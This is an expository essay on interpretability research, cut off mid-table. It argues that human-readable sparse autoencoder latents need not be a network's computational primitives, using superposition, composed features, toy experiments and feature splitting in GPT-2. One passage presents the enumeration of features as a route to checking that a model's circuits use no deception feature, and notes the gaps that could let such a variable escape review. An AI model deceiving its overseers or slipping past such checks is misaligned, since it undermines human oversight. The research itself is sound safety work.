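# Why a human-interpretable feature need not be a basic unit of a network's computation

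## What it means to be interpretable, and what it means to be a primitive

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training process, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs. Training produces that algorithm by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. To describe the algorithm, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. Since 2023, many of them have relied on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a network's internal activity into thousands of components. A person can label a good share of these components at a glance, with names such as "Arabic text", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "plural nouns".

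Showing that the network computes with these nameable components requires a separate argument, because a component can be easy to interpret and still combine several smaller variables or be only part of a larger one. It can also reflect a pattern in the text that the network never uses.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A network processes its input layer by layer. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activation, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In many layers, the individual numbers are called neurons. Some neurons respond to one thing, as researchers at first hoped all of them would, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

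The usual diagnosis is that the meaningful quantities lie along directions that cut across the neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this picture. If feature i has the direction wᵢ and takes the value fᵢ on the current input, then the activation h is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

They expected this arrangement because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and then applies a simple non-linear function, so it can pick out in a single step whatever lies along one direction. A feature encoded in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

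"Feature" in that formula means a property of the input, or a variable, that the network represents. Many authors also use the word for the neuron or direction that carries the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the property the content and the neuron or direction the vehicle. The distinction is useful here because a researcher can be right about the content (this direction is active on text with positive sentiment) but wrong to think that the vehicle is a distinct part of the network.

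A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, a number that grows exponentially with n, and networks can exploit this. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list x of made-up features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then recover the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In a network with five features, two dimensions and a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the number of features stored depended on how often they were present. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced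 like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap.

Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on only one input in ten thousand. Rare features can therefore share a number with few errors, provided the readout is non-linear. The best linear readout of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

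If real networks work like this, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal the features, and neither will any method that finds no more directions than there are dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. They run the larger network on a great deal of text, record its activation x at one chosen layer, and train the SAE to rebuild x out of a few items from a long list. The first half, the encoder, computes

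f(x) = ReLU(Ex + a)

where E is a matrix of learned weights and a is a learned offset. Each of the m entries of f(x) is the activation value of one latent. The second half, the decoder, adds up a vector for every latent that is active:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the whole set of directions is the dictionary, and m is the dictionary's size. "Latent" has come into use because, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "feature" already referred to several different ideas. Training adjusts E, a, b and the directions to make the following loss small:

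L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises codes that are not sparse. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activation values. L0, the number of active latents, is commonly used to evaluate the finished dictionary. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is traded for sparsity. The penalty is needed because, with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same x, and the penalty selects among them by favouring those with few active latents.

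In that 2023 work, the team studied a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail.

The loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards. Bricken and colleagues noted this and counted it as an advantage, since effects on the output could then serve as an independent check on the latents. But it also means two dictionaries with equal error and equal sparsity have the same loss, even if only one matches how the next layer uses the activation.

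### Monosemantic, atomic, canonical, influential

In practice, researchers judge whether a latent is interpretable by its activity on text. Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. A language model writes a short explanation of the latent from passages on which it is strongly active, and a second model uses that explanation to predict the latent's behaviour on held-out passages. The result depends on the two models, the choice of text and how finely one divides up concepts. The procedure does not examine the layers that come after the latent.

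A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent, nameable concept. A latent that is active only on red triangles is monosemantic, but it is not atomic, because "red" and "triangle" are smaller units of the same kind. Everyday concepts offer little guidance on where to stop dividing. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is more or less simple than "dog".

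"Atomic" also has a weaker sense. Zhang and Wang use it for a unit that an explanation credits directly and doesn't split further within the chosen scheme. Under that definition, an analyst can make "red triangle" atomic by choosing a scheme that contains it, whereas the analyst would have to discover whether it is atomic in the stronger sense.

Canonical units belong to the stronger sense. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic. Monosemanticity applies to each latent separately, so a dictionary of ten thousand clearly readable latents could still contain hundreds of near-duplicates or leave out much of what the layer represents. Zhang and Wang therefore ask for five properties together: no redundancy, completeness,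 monosemanticity, no latents that never fire, and few active latents per input. They add that even a dictionary with all five might not support causal claims, because those depend on whether and how later layers use the latents.

Causal influence is a further property. Researchers test it by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation, or removing it, and observing the output. If the output changes as expected, that is much better evidence than a label, but the latent may still not be a basic unit of the computation. Suppose a network stores "red" along a direction r and "triangle" along a direction t, and its later steps read the two separately. A red-triangle latent will have a decoder direction close to r + t. Adding that vector raises both variables, so the output shifts towards red triangles, as expected from the label, even though no step of the network handles r + t as a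 single variable.

Shi and colleagues sort the possible claims about a feature into six levels:

1. Some readout of the activation does better than guessing at the feature's value.
2. A stated type of readout recovers the value accurately.
3. A method has found the feature's actual direction.
4. The network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces its activation.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researcher has proposed.
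6. The account correctly predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

According to the survey, the levels do not generally imply one another, so evidence for one claim can leave another open. For example, the values can be recoverable while the directions remain undetermined. The survey does not include a good label among the levels, and it notes that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

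### What makes a unit a primitive

A computational primitive is a variable or operation that the network's own later steps read, write or apply as one unit. Whether a latent is a primitive depends on how those steps use it, so its pattern of activity is not enough to tell.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, on which the network's computations run. To find features of the activations, one could look for the decomposition that describes each layer's activations in the fewest bits. To find features of the model, they propose drawing a causal graph of the whole network, with a node for every feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another. The right decomposition makes this graph as simple as possible,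 with the fewest edges and with separate modules for circuits that do different jobs. They argue that studying activations in isolation will tend to find the features of the activations.

Under this criterion, a latent can be a primitive in one network but not in another, even though it could be active on exactly the same inputs in both and readers would give it the same name. Take three colours and three shapes, and suppose that six later steps each respond to a different colour or shape. A factored representation, with one latent for each property, needs six nodes and six edges. A composed representation, with one latent for each combination, needs nine nodes and eighteen edges, because each node connects to one colour step and one shape step. The factored representation is smaller, so a red-triangle latent is not a primitive here. Now suppose that there is only one later step, and that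 it responds only to red triangles. A red-triangle latent needs one edge, while separate latents for "red" and "triangle" need two, so in this network the red-triangle latent is a primitive.

Chughtai and Bushnaq present this criterion as one attempt at a definition, and it leaves open how to trade fewer edges against cleaner modules. It does give a reason to consider units other than neurons. If thousands of neurons each take part in many unrelated jobs, a graph with neurons as its nodes will be very tangled, and another choice of nodes may show the same computation far more clearly. Neurons otherwise have a strong claim to be the basic units, since the non-linear function acts on them one by one. Bricken and colleagues call the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network, though a poor unit for human understanding.

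Researchers don't agree on a definition of "feature" either. Elhage and colleagues considered three in 2022. The first counted any function of the input as a feature, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second required a property that humans understand. That seemed too narrow, because AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might rely on a chemical regularity that nobody has yet recognised. The third counted any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third while admitting that it was slightly circular, and they thought it unwise to settle the question early. The second definition requires features to be interpretable, and the third requires something closer to being a primitive, so the founding paper already used one word for both ideas. Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions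 "elusive" in 2025. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Smith distinguishes two hypotheses behind the enthusiasm for SAEs. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or the vast majority of them this way. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported but the strong one speculative, because even a long list of successful examples is little evidence for a claim about nearly all features. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have since shown the strong hypothesis to be false for some models.

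The monosemanticity assumption, as Smith calls it, is that each of these directions stands for something a person can interpret in isolation. This claim is separate from the two hypotheses, which are not about human understanding. If the assumption and the strong hypothesis are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Few researchers defend that combination outright, but Smith finds that common practice relies on it. For example, anyone who ranks dictionaries by the share of latents with a clear description assumes that good latents have one.

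Smith gives a hypothetical example of what this practice could miss, a loop counter. A program that repeats a procedure a fixed number of times keeps a count, which it reads and updates on every pass, so the counter is a very clear case of a primitive. Yet it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who collected the inputs on which the counter was high would find no common theme, and would understand it only after understanding the program. The closest thing Smith believes researchers have observed is a feature for "nth item in a list", which counts items in the text and is therefore still a property of the input.

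In another example, Smith used SAEs to study how small Pythia language models handle relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these latents looked more specialised in the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset. Someone naming them from those passages would have chosen a narrower name than their role in the circuit justified. Following Wittgenstein, Smith thinks that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary between contexts.

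Readability and primitiveness can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Later steps handle it as one unit | Later steps do not handle it as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can read it in isolation** | "Red", in a network that reads colour separately from shape | "Red triangle", in the same network |
| **A person cannot read it in isolation** | A loop counter | A direction picked at random |

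Because all four cells are possible, neither property implies the other. How often they coincide in trained networks is an empirical question, but there are reasonable grounds to expect that they often do. Elhage and colleagues observed that a later neuron can easily read anything that lies along a direction. Similar features also appear in different models, which Bricken and colleagues took as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single network.

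### The plan to list every feature

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had a practical reason to hope that features were the true units of computation. They wanted some way to gain confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing cannot cover every situation, but a full list of features might, because it would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", so researchers could make claims about every feature. The claim they had in mind was along the lines of "no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in these particular circuits". They did not expect to show safety by finding no deception feature at all, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too.

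A year later, in 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote of a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones could be created. Leask and colleagues cite that work as the source of the conjecture that a large enough dictionary would identify the "true features". But Bricken and colleagues were more cautious than the paper's reputation suggests. They said they were agnostic about whether models consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

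The listing plan needs much more than readable entries. A reviewer who checks every latent for danger will miss whatever the dictionary leaves out. The reviewer may also approve a dangerous variable that the dictionary has split across dozens of narrow latents with harmless names, or a latent whose name fits only its strongest activations. Smith also raises the possibility that a network can act on knowledge it doesn't store anywhere as an explicit variable, in which case no list of variables will be enough. For these reasons, Smith doubts that listing is a good strategy if the strong hypothesis is false.

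More modest uses of SAEs do not require the strong hypothesis. Smith, who worked on SAEs himself, thought that SAEs could be a useful direction even if the strong hypothesis is false, though they probably depend on some combination of the weak hypothesis and superposition. A monitor that flags Arabic passages needs only a latent that reliably tracks Arabic, whether the network treats "Arabic" as one variable or as twenty.

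## Coloured shapes: why a sparsity penalty rewards combinations

In a network that processes colour and shape separately, a "red triangle" latent is easy to interpret but is not a basic unit of the computation. An SAE may still learn such latents because its loss rewards sparsity, and latents for combinations are often sparser than separate latents for colour and shape.

Chughtai and Bushnaq illustrate this with four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. They suppose that the network's later layers read colour and shape independently. A factored dictionary has separate latents for colours and shapes, so two are active on every object. A composed dictionary has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, so only one is active. Both dictionaries have four latents and can reconstruct the activations exactly, but the composed one is sparser. Chughtai and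 Bushnaq conclude that an SAE with four latents will learn the composed dictionary. They doubt that adjusting the strength of the sparsity penalty would help, because the composed dictionary is sparser whatever the strength.

### The cost of a single input

The L1 penalty also favours the combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length one. If both features have an amplitude of 1 (the amplitude is the value fᵢ in the sum of features), the activation is u + v. Two separate latents reconstruct it with activation values of 1 and 1, so the L1 is 2. A single "blue square" latent points along the diagonal between u and v. Its direction also has length one, because researchers usually fix the length of decoder directions so that an SAE can't lower the penalty by pairing long directions with small activation values. This latent reconstructs u + v with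 a single value of √2, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides u and v, so the L1 is only about 1.41.

The diagonal latent can win even where it fits the input badly. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs with the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where h is the activation and ĥ its reconstruction. Suppose that "blue" has an amplitude of 0.9, "square" has one of 0.5, and λ is 0.3:

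| | Error term | L1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate latents | 0 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| One diagonal latent | 0.075 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The diagonal latent gets the proportions wrong, but its lower penalty more than offsets the added error. These figures ignore shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to push activation values below the ones that reconstruct best. If the latents took the values that minimize error plus penalty on this input, the totals would be about 0.37 for the separate latents and 0.35 for the diagonal one. The advantage disappears when one feature is much stronger than the other. With amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1, again ignoring shrinkage, the total is 0.30 for the separate latents and 0.60 for the diagonal one.

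### Networks can use either code

Anders and colleagues took the idea of coloured shapes from Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023), which borrowed it from Thorpe's 1989 work on neural codes. Five colours and three shapes make fifteen objects. A local code has fifteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code has eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. A dense code needs only four neurons, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns.

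The local code has advantages that could lead a network to use it, even though it looks wasteful. A neuron in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, by adding up the right inputs. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape neurons can do that. The local code can also represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without ambiguity about which colour goes with which shape.

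Olah points out that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, would find "red" in the local code by adding up the neurons for red objects. Yet Olah doesn't think this network should count as having a "red" feature. So researchers with a probe can make the opposite mistake to the SAE's, and find separate properties in a network that represents only combinations.

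The note also explains why composition and superposition compete. A set of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so m neurons can represent only m features. If only one feature occurs at a time, each pattern can represent a different feature, so the same neurons can represent exponentially many. Networks can mix the two strategies when features are sparse, because combinations that rarely occur leave patterns free for other features.

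### How a rare feature can lose its latent

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, had described the incentive to learn combinations about a year before Chughtai and Bushnaq, and had pointed out a further cost. Till imagines a layer with three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one latent for each feature. But it could also learn one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together. If x₁ and x₂ are the amplitudes of features 1 and 2, and each is either 0 or 1, an encoder can do this with

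ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Exactly one of these latents is above zero whenever feature 1, feature 2 or both are present. Without the minus signs, the single-feature latents would stay above zero when both features were present, and the combination latent would not reduce the sparsity penalty.

This leaves no latent for feature 3. Under the loss above, with amplitudes of 1 and λ = 0.3, the combination latent lowers the loss by 0.3 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.18, each time features 1 and 2 occur together. Each time feature 3 occurs on its own, the error is higher by 1 and the penalty is lower by 0.3, so the loss rises by 0.7. Leaving out feature 3 therefore lowers the average loss once the pair is about four times as common as feature 3. All three latents might still have sensible labels, and a reader could not tell from the labels that a feature was missing.

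A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. A fourth latent might represent feature 3, but if features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, it might represent a second mixture of them instead. A weaker penalty reduces the incentive to combine features, but also the incentive to represent each feature with a single latent. Till saw no reason to expect any penalty strength to avoid both problems, and suspected that combinations explain why broad latents split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow.

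Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises similarity between decoder directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A "blue square" direction has a high cosine with both "blue" and "square", so the extra term would penalise keeping all three.

### Two colours and two shapes in a plane

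Anders and colleagues tested the argument in the smallest network that could show it, the toy network of Elhage and colleagues with four input features and two hidden dimensions. We can call two of the features colours and the other two shapes. Every input contained exactly one colour and one shape, all four pairs were equally common, and the amplitudes were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

After training, the network stored the two colours in opposite directions along one line and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. Each activation is therefore a point in a plane, where the horizontal coordinate gives the colour and the vertical coordinate gives the shape. Anders and colleagues were surprised to find superposition here, since each feature was present on half of all inputs. The network could overlap the two colours because they never occurred together, and the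 same was true of the shapes.

The team then trained SAEs on these points with five learning rates and five values of λ from 0.01 to 1. An SAE's decoder directions would lie along the axes if it had recovered the original features, and along the diagonals if it had learned combinations.

In one dataset, the colour and the shape on each input had the same amplitude, and most of the directions the SAEs learned were off the axes. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any original feature. In another dataset, the two amplitudes varied independently, so the activations were no longer limited to four fixed combinations. Anders and colleagues did not expect this to strengthen the effect, but the SAEs now learned almost perfect diagonals at nearly every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found individual features, but other runs with the same settings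 reached a lower loss with combinations.

The SAEs may have failed to separate colour from shape because neither ever appeared alone in the data. The team therefore made another dataset in which 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More of the best SAEs now found the original features, but some still didn't, and neither the learning rate nor λ reliably predicted which would.

They also tried Till's remedy, a penalty on the cosines between latents. It failed because four directions along the axes make the same angles with one another as four along the diagonals, so the penalty is the same for both sets. Penalising the absolute value of the cosine sometimes made the result worse by leaving two latents with the same direction. Each of these two has cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three latents, which add up to 1. To reach the unoccupied direction, one of them would have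 to pass through a point where all three cosines have an absolute value of 0.71, for a total of 2.12. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so the latent stays where it is.

### Were the combinations the true features?

Lawrence, a commenter on the post, argued that the datasets did not have the features their makers intended. When colour and shape share an amplitude A, every point lies on one of the two diagonals. One diagonal latent reconstructs each point exactly with a value of √2A, while the axis latents need a total of 2A. The combinations are therefore the natural description of these data, and an SAE that finds them is correct. Anders agreed, writing that the dataset's actual features were not the ones he had wanted, and that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. After a month of further attempts, he no longer thought pairs of mutually exclusive features were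 the best way to study the problem.

Lawrence made a similar point about the dataset with independent amplitudes, whose points fill a square evenly, and called the square's diagonals its principal directions. That term is not strictly accurate, because principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, and in both datasets the variance is the same in every direction. The L1 penalty, however, is lower for the diagonals. Averaged over the square, an exact reconstruction has an L1 of 1 with latents along the axes and about 0.94 with latents along the diagonals.

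The same calculation casts doubt on the result with single features. If three quarters of the inputs lie on the axes, and the network still stores colour and shape at right angles, an exact reconstruction has an average L1 of about 0.63 with axis latents and 0.77 with diagonal ones. The loss therefore favours the original features, and the remaining combinations probably came from training runs that got stuck at a worse solution. Till had noticed signs of this in the equal-amplitude dataset, where the best solution was perfectly diagonal but few runs came close to it.

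Another reader, Ali, objected more generally that an SAE is trained only on activations, which don't record the axes the experimenter used to generate them. The same points could have come from a different set of axes. Ali therefore considered the SAEs successful, because they had found four directions that account for the data, and thought that no extra term in the loss would recover the original axes. Anders accepted that the data could have come from another basis, but worried about the implications for language. If the latents were "'the' in context A", "'the' in context B" and "'the' in context C", he did not know how to recover "the".

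Ali's argument needs qualifying when the amplitudes are independent. In that case, a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, whereas its two diagonal coordinates constrain each other. A method that searched for statistically independent coordinates could therefore find the original axes in that dataset. It would still have found a property of the data, which the network might or might not use.

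We can check what the toy network uses because it has only one step after h. In that step, each output is computed from h's component along the direction of a single colour or shape. The original features are therefore the primitives, even in the dataset where Lawrence's criticism is entirely correct. In that dataset, an SAE trained on h can find only the diagonals, which best describe the activations, although the axes best describe the network's computation.

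### When separate features are the sparser choice

Anders and colleagues noted that two mutually exclusive colours and two mutually exclusive shapes are a special case. With ten of each, there would be 20 features and 100 pairs, so each feature would occur on 10% of inputs and each pair on 1%. They expected SAEs to recover the separate features in such cases, except perhaps where one colour nearly always occurred with one shape.

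The comparison also changes when several features from each group are active at once. If k features are active in each of two groups, a factored dictionary needs 2k active latents, and a composed dictionary needs k², one for every pair that is present:

| Features active in each group | Factored latents active | Composed latents active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

In Bushnaq's example, two groups each have nine features, with an average of three active in each group. The factored dictionary has fewer latents than the composed one (18 rather than 81) and fewer of them active (six rather than nine), so Bushnaq expects a well-tuned SAE to learn it.

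That comparison counts active latents, but an L1 penalty sums their activations, so it can still favour the combinations. If all six features have an amplitude of 1, the factored latents' activations sum to 6, while those of nine equally active composed latents sum to only about 4.2. However, the composed dictionary needs more than four times as many directions. And if each of its latents gives equal weight to its two parts, it can't exactly reconstruct an input with two features from one group and four from the other.

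Other toy experiments show that SAEs can separate features that tend to occur together. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE with as many latents as there were features recovered two correlated features perfectly. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that the result depends on L0. Its data came from five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the feature they tended to occur with.

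A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restricted the SAE to an L0 of 5, it learned a dictionary that mixed features together. This dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88. Researchers often rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which here would have placed the mixed dictionary above the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. Choosing the right L0 would not solve the problem of the four objects, though. With two active latents allowed, a dictionary of single properties such as "blue" and "square" and a dictionary of combinations such as "blue square" both reconstruct every object exactly, so reconstruction error does not favour the single properties.

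### Looking for combinations in language models

Till's remedy has worked better in large models than it did in the plane. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added a penalty on high cosines to SAEs with 65,536 latents and trained them on Google's two-billion-weight model Gemma-2-2B. To measure how far the latents were combinations, they trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first and recorded how much of those directions it could explain using four latents at a time. At one layer, the share fell from 49% for an ordinary SAE to 34% with the penalty. In one example, an ordinary SAE's latent for the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two latents from the SAE trained with the penalty, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles.

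Till had reasoned that if features were not close to perpendicular, forcing them apart would make reconstruction much worse. At the layer with those results, the share of variance explained by the SAE fell only from 84.3% to 83.6%. This supports describing the activations in terms of nearly perpendicular features. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes, because the penalty pushes directions apart whether or not later layers use them separately. *MetaSAEs* (2026) targets combinations more directly, by penalising a latent when a small second dictionary can reconstruct its direction from a few parts.

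Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether ordinary dictionaries treat a description as the sum of its parts. If they do, the latents active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", and some latents for "yellow" should be added. The team gave models sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off when adjectives were added. In toy data built from known features, sufficiently wide SAEs did represent combinations as sums of their parts.

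The experiment rules out the simple factored picture, in which a dictionary represents a noun with the same latents whatever adjective comes before it. But the losses don't show that a "yellow shovel" latent had replaced the missing ones. In the middle layers of one model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, so some of the information may have been used before the layer the team examined. SAEs designed to stop specific latents from taking over from general ones also showed much the same losses.

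### When the network itself needs combinations

A plain sum of features also doesn't record how the features are related, so a network may need another way to represent this. The sum red + blue + circle + square is the same for a red circle next to a blue square as for a blue circle next to a red square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes this point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. The paper surveys ways a network could record such relations and works out what an SAE would find in each case.

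A simple method is to transform one of the two items before adding it to the other. If x and y are the vectors for the two items, the network stores x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix that sends each feature direction vᵢ to a new direction Avᵢ. An SAE would then find two latents for every feature, one along vᵢ and one along Avᵢ. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. The two latents would have the same meaning, but later layers could use them differently. For example, an attention layer might use this method to add information about the previous word to the current word. "The current word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" would have separate directions, and the direction that best detects toxic text might not be the best one for preventing it.

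Another method multiplies the two vectors together, which gives every pair of features its own direction. A thousand features would then produce up to a million directions. Wattenberg and Viégas saw a resemblance to the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which had separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. They also warn that some combinations may be too rare for an SAE to find. But if researchers could automatically factor such a list of combinations, they might recover a much shorter list of basic features.

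Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and it is an open question how far trained networks use these mechanisms. But the mechanisms mean that a latent for "preposition in poetry" has at least two possible explanations. The SAE may have merged two features that the network uses separately, or the network may have bound them together because its computation uses the combination.

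We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from the number of active latents. Bushnaq points out that the factored dictionary is sparser for the two groups of nine features, but the network could still be using the 81 combinations, perhaps because they make a later computation easier. So an SAE can combine features that the network uses separately, or split combinations that the network uses whole. Mathematicians have proved that sparse data have only one dictionary under suitable conditions, but that dictionary could still differ from the one the network uses.

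One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post thought the question moot, arguing that a network does not think in terms of "red" or "red square" and that an interpreter's job is to translate its activity into terms people understand. The effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents on later layers add up to the effect of "red", so in the commenter's view the composed dictionary misrepresents nothing. Bushnaq replied that the same argument would defend individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and can be combined to give every feature. Researchers look for other units because neurons do not make the computation clear. For Bushnaq, working out the network's features from what it does downstream is the whole job of a decomposition. The commenter answered that researchers can learn from a composed dictionary, but not from neurons, that a layer represents "red" and "square",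 and that this would already be an achievement. The commenter thus gives a good reason to value a composed dictionary as a list of what a layer represents, but gives up the claim that its entries are the units with which the network computes.

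## GPT-2 dictionaries of growing size: latents that split and latents that decompose

To look for combinations in a language model's dictionary, researchers can train dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations and compare their latents. Bricken and colleagues did this with their one-layer transformer in 2023. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents were active on base64. One was mostly active on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. The third latent's pattern was unclear until the team noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more for base64. As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents replace a broad one, which the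 team called feature splitting.

This pattern led Bricken and colleagues to conjecture that a large enough dictionary would find the "true features". Smaller dictionaries would summarize those features, covering roughly the same range with less specific latents. If so, researchers would not need to know the correct number of features in advance.

The narrower latents did differ in their effects on the output. A general latent for "the" in mathematical prose made "denominator" and "theorem" more likely next words, while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues also saw a reason for the network itself to use combinations of word and context. In a one-layer network, the latents' contributions to the score of each possible next word roughly add up. If "the" and "physics" were separate units, one would raise the scores of all the words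 that tend to follow "the", and the other would raise those of all the words common in physics. A single unit for "the" in physics can raise "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" more selectively. The team acknowledged that their L1 penalty might be producing these combinations, but thought the network probably used them to some extent.

Splitting can happen even if the network stores the broad feature separately. Suppose the activation on a base64 digit is the sum of a "base64" direction and a "digit" direction. As with coloured shapes, using one latent for the sum is sparser than using two separate latents. Once the dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every such sum, it no longer needs the broad latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting is not evidence that a network lacks the broad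 concept. The broad latent may also remain but fail to activate on some inputs where narrower latents activate instead.

Larger dictionaries don't always divide features more finely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested dictionaries on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task designed to limit the number of meaningful features. With an L1 strength of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept growing at every size tested, and at 10 the features disappeared. In text-embedding models, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found broad latents that disappeared as dictionaries grew and returned in still larger ones.

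### Moving latents between dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implies that a larger dictionary mostly refines what a smaller one already contains. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call SAE stitching, which moves latents from one dictionary into another. They used eight SAEs trained on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. All eight SAEs were trained with the same sparsity penalty on the same 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one).

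| Dictionary size | Latents active on average (L0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
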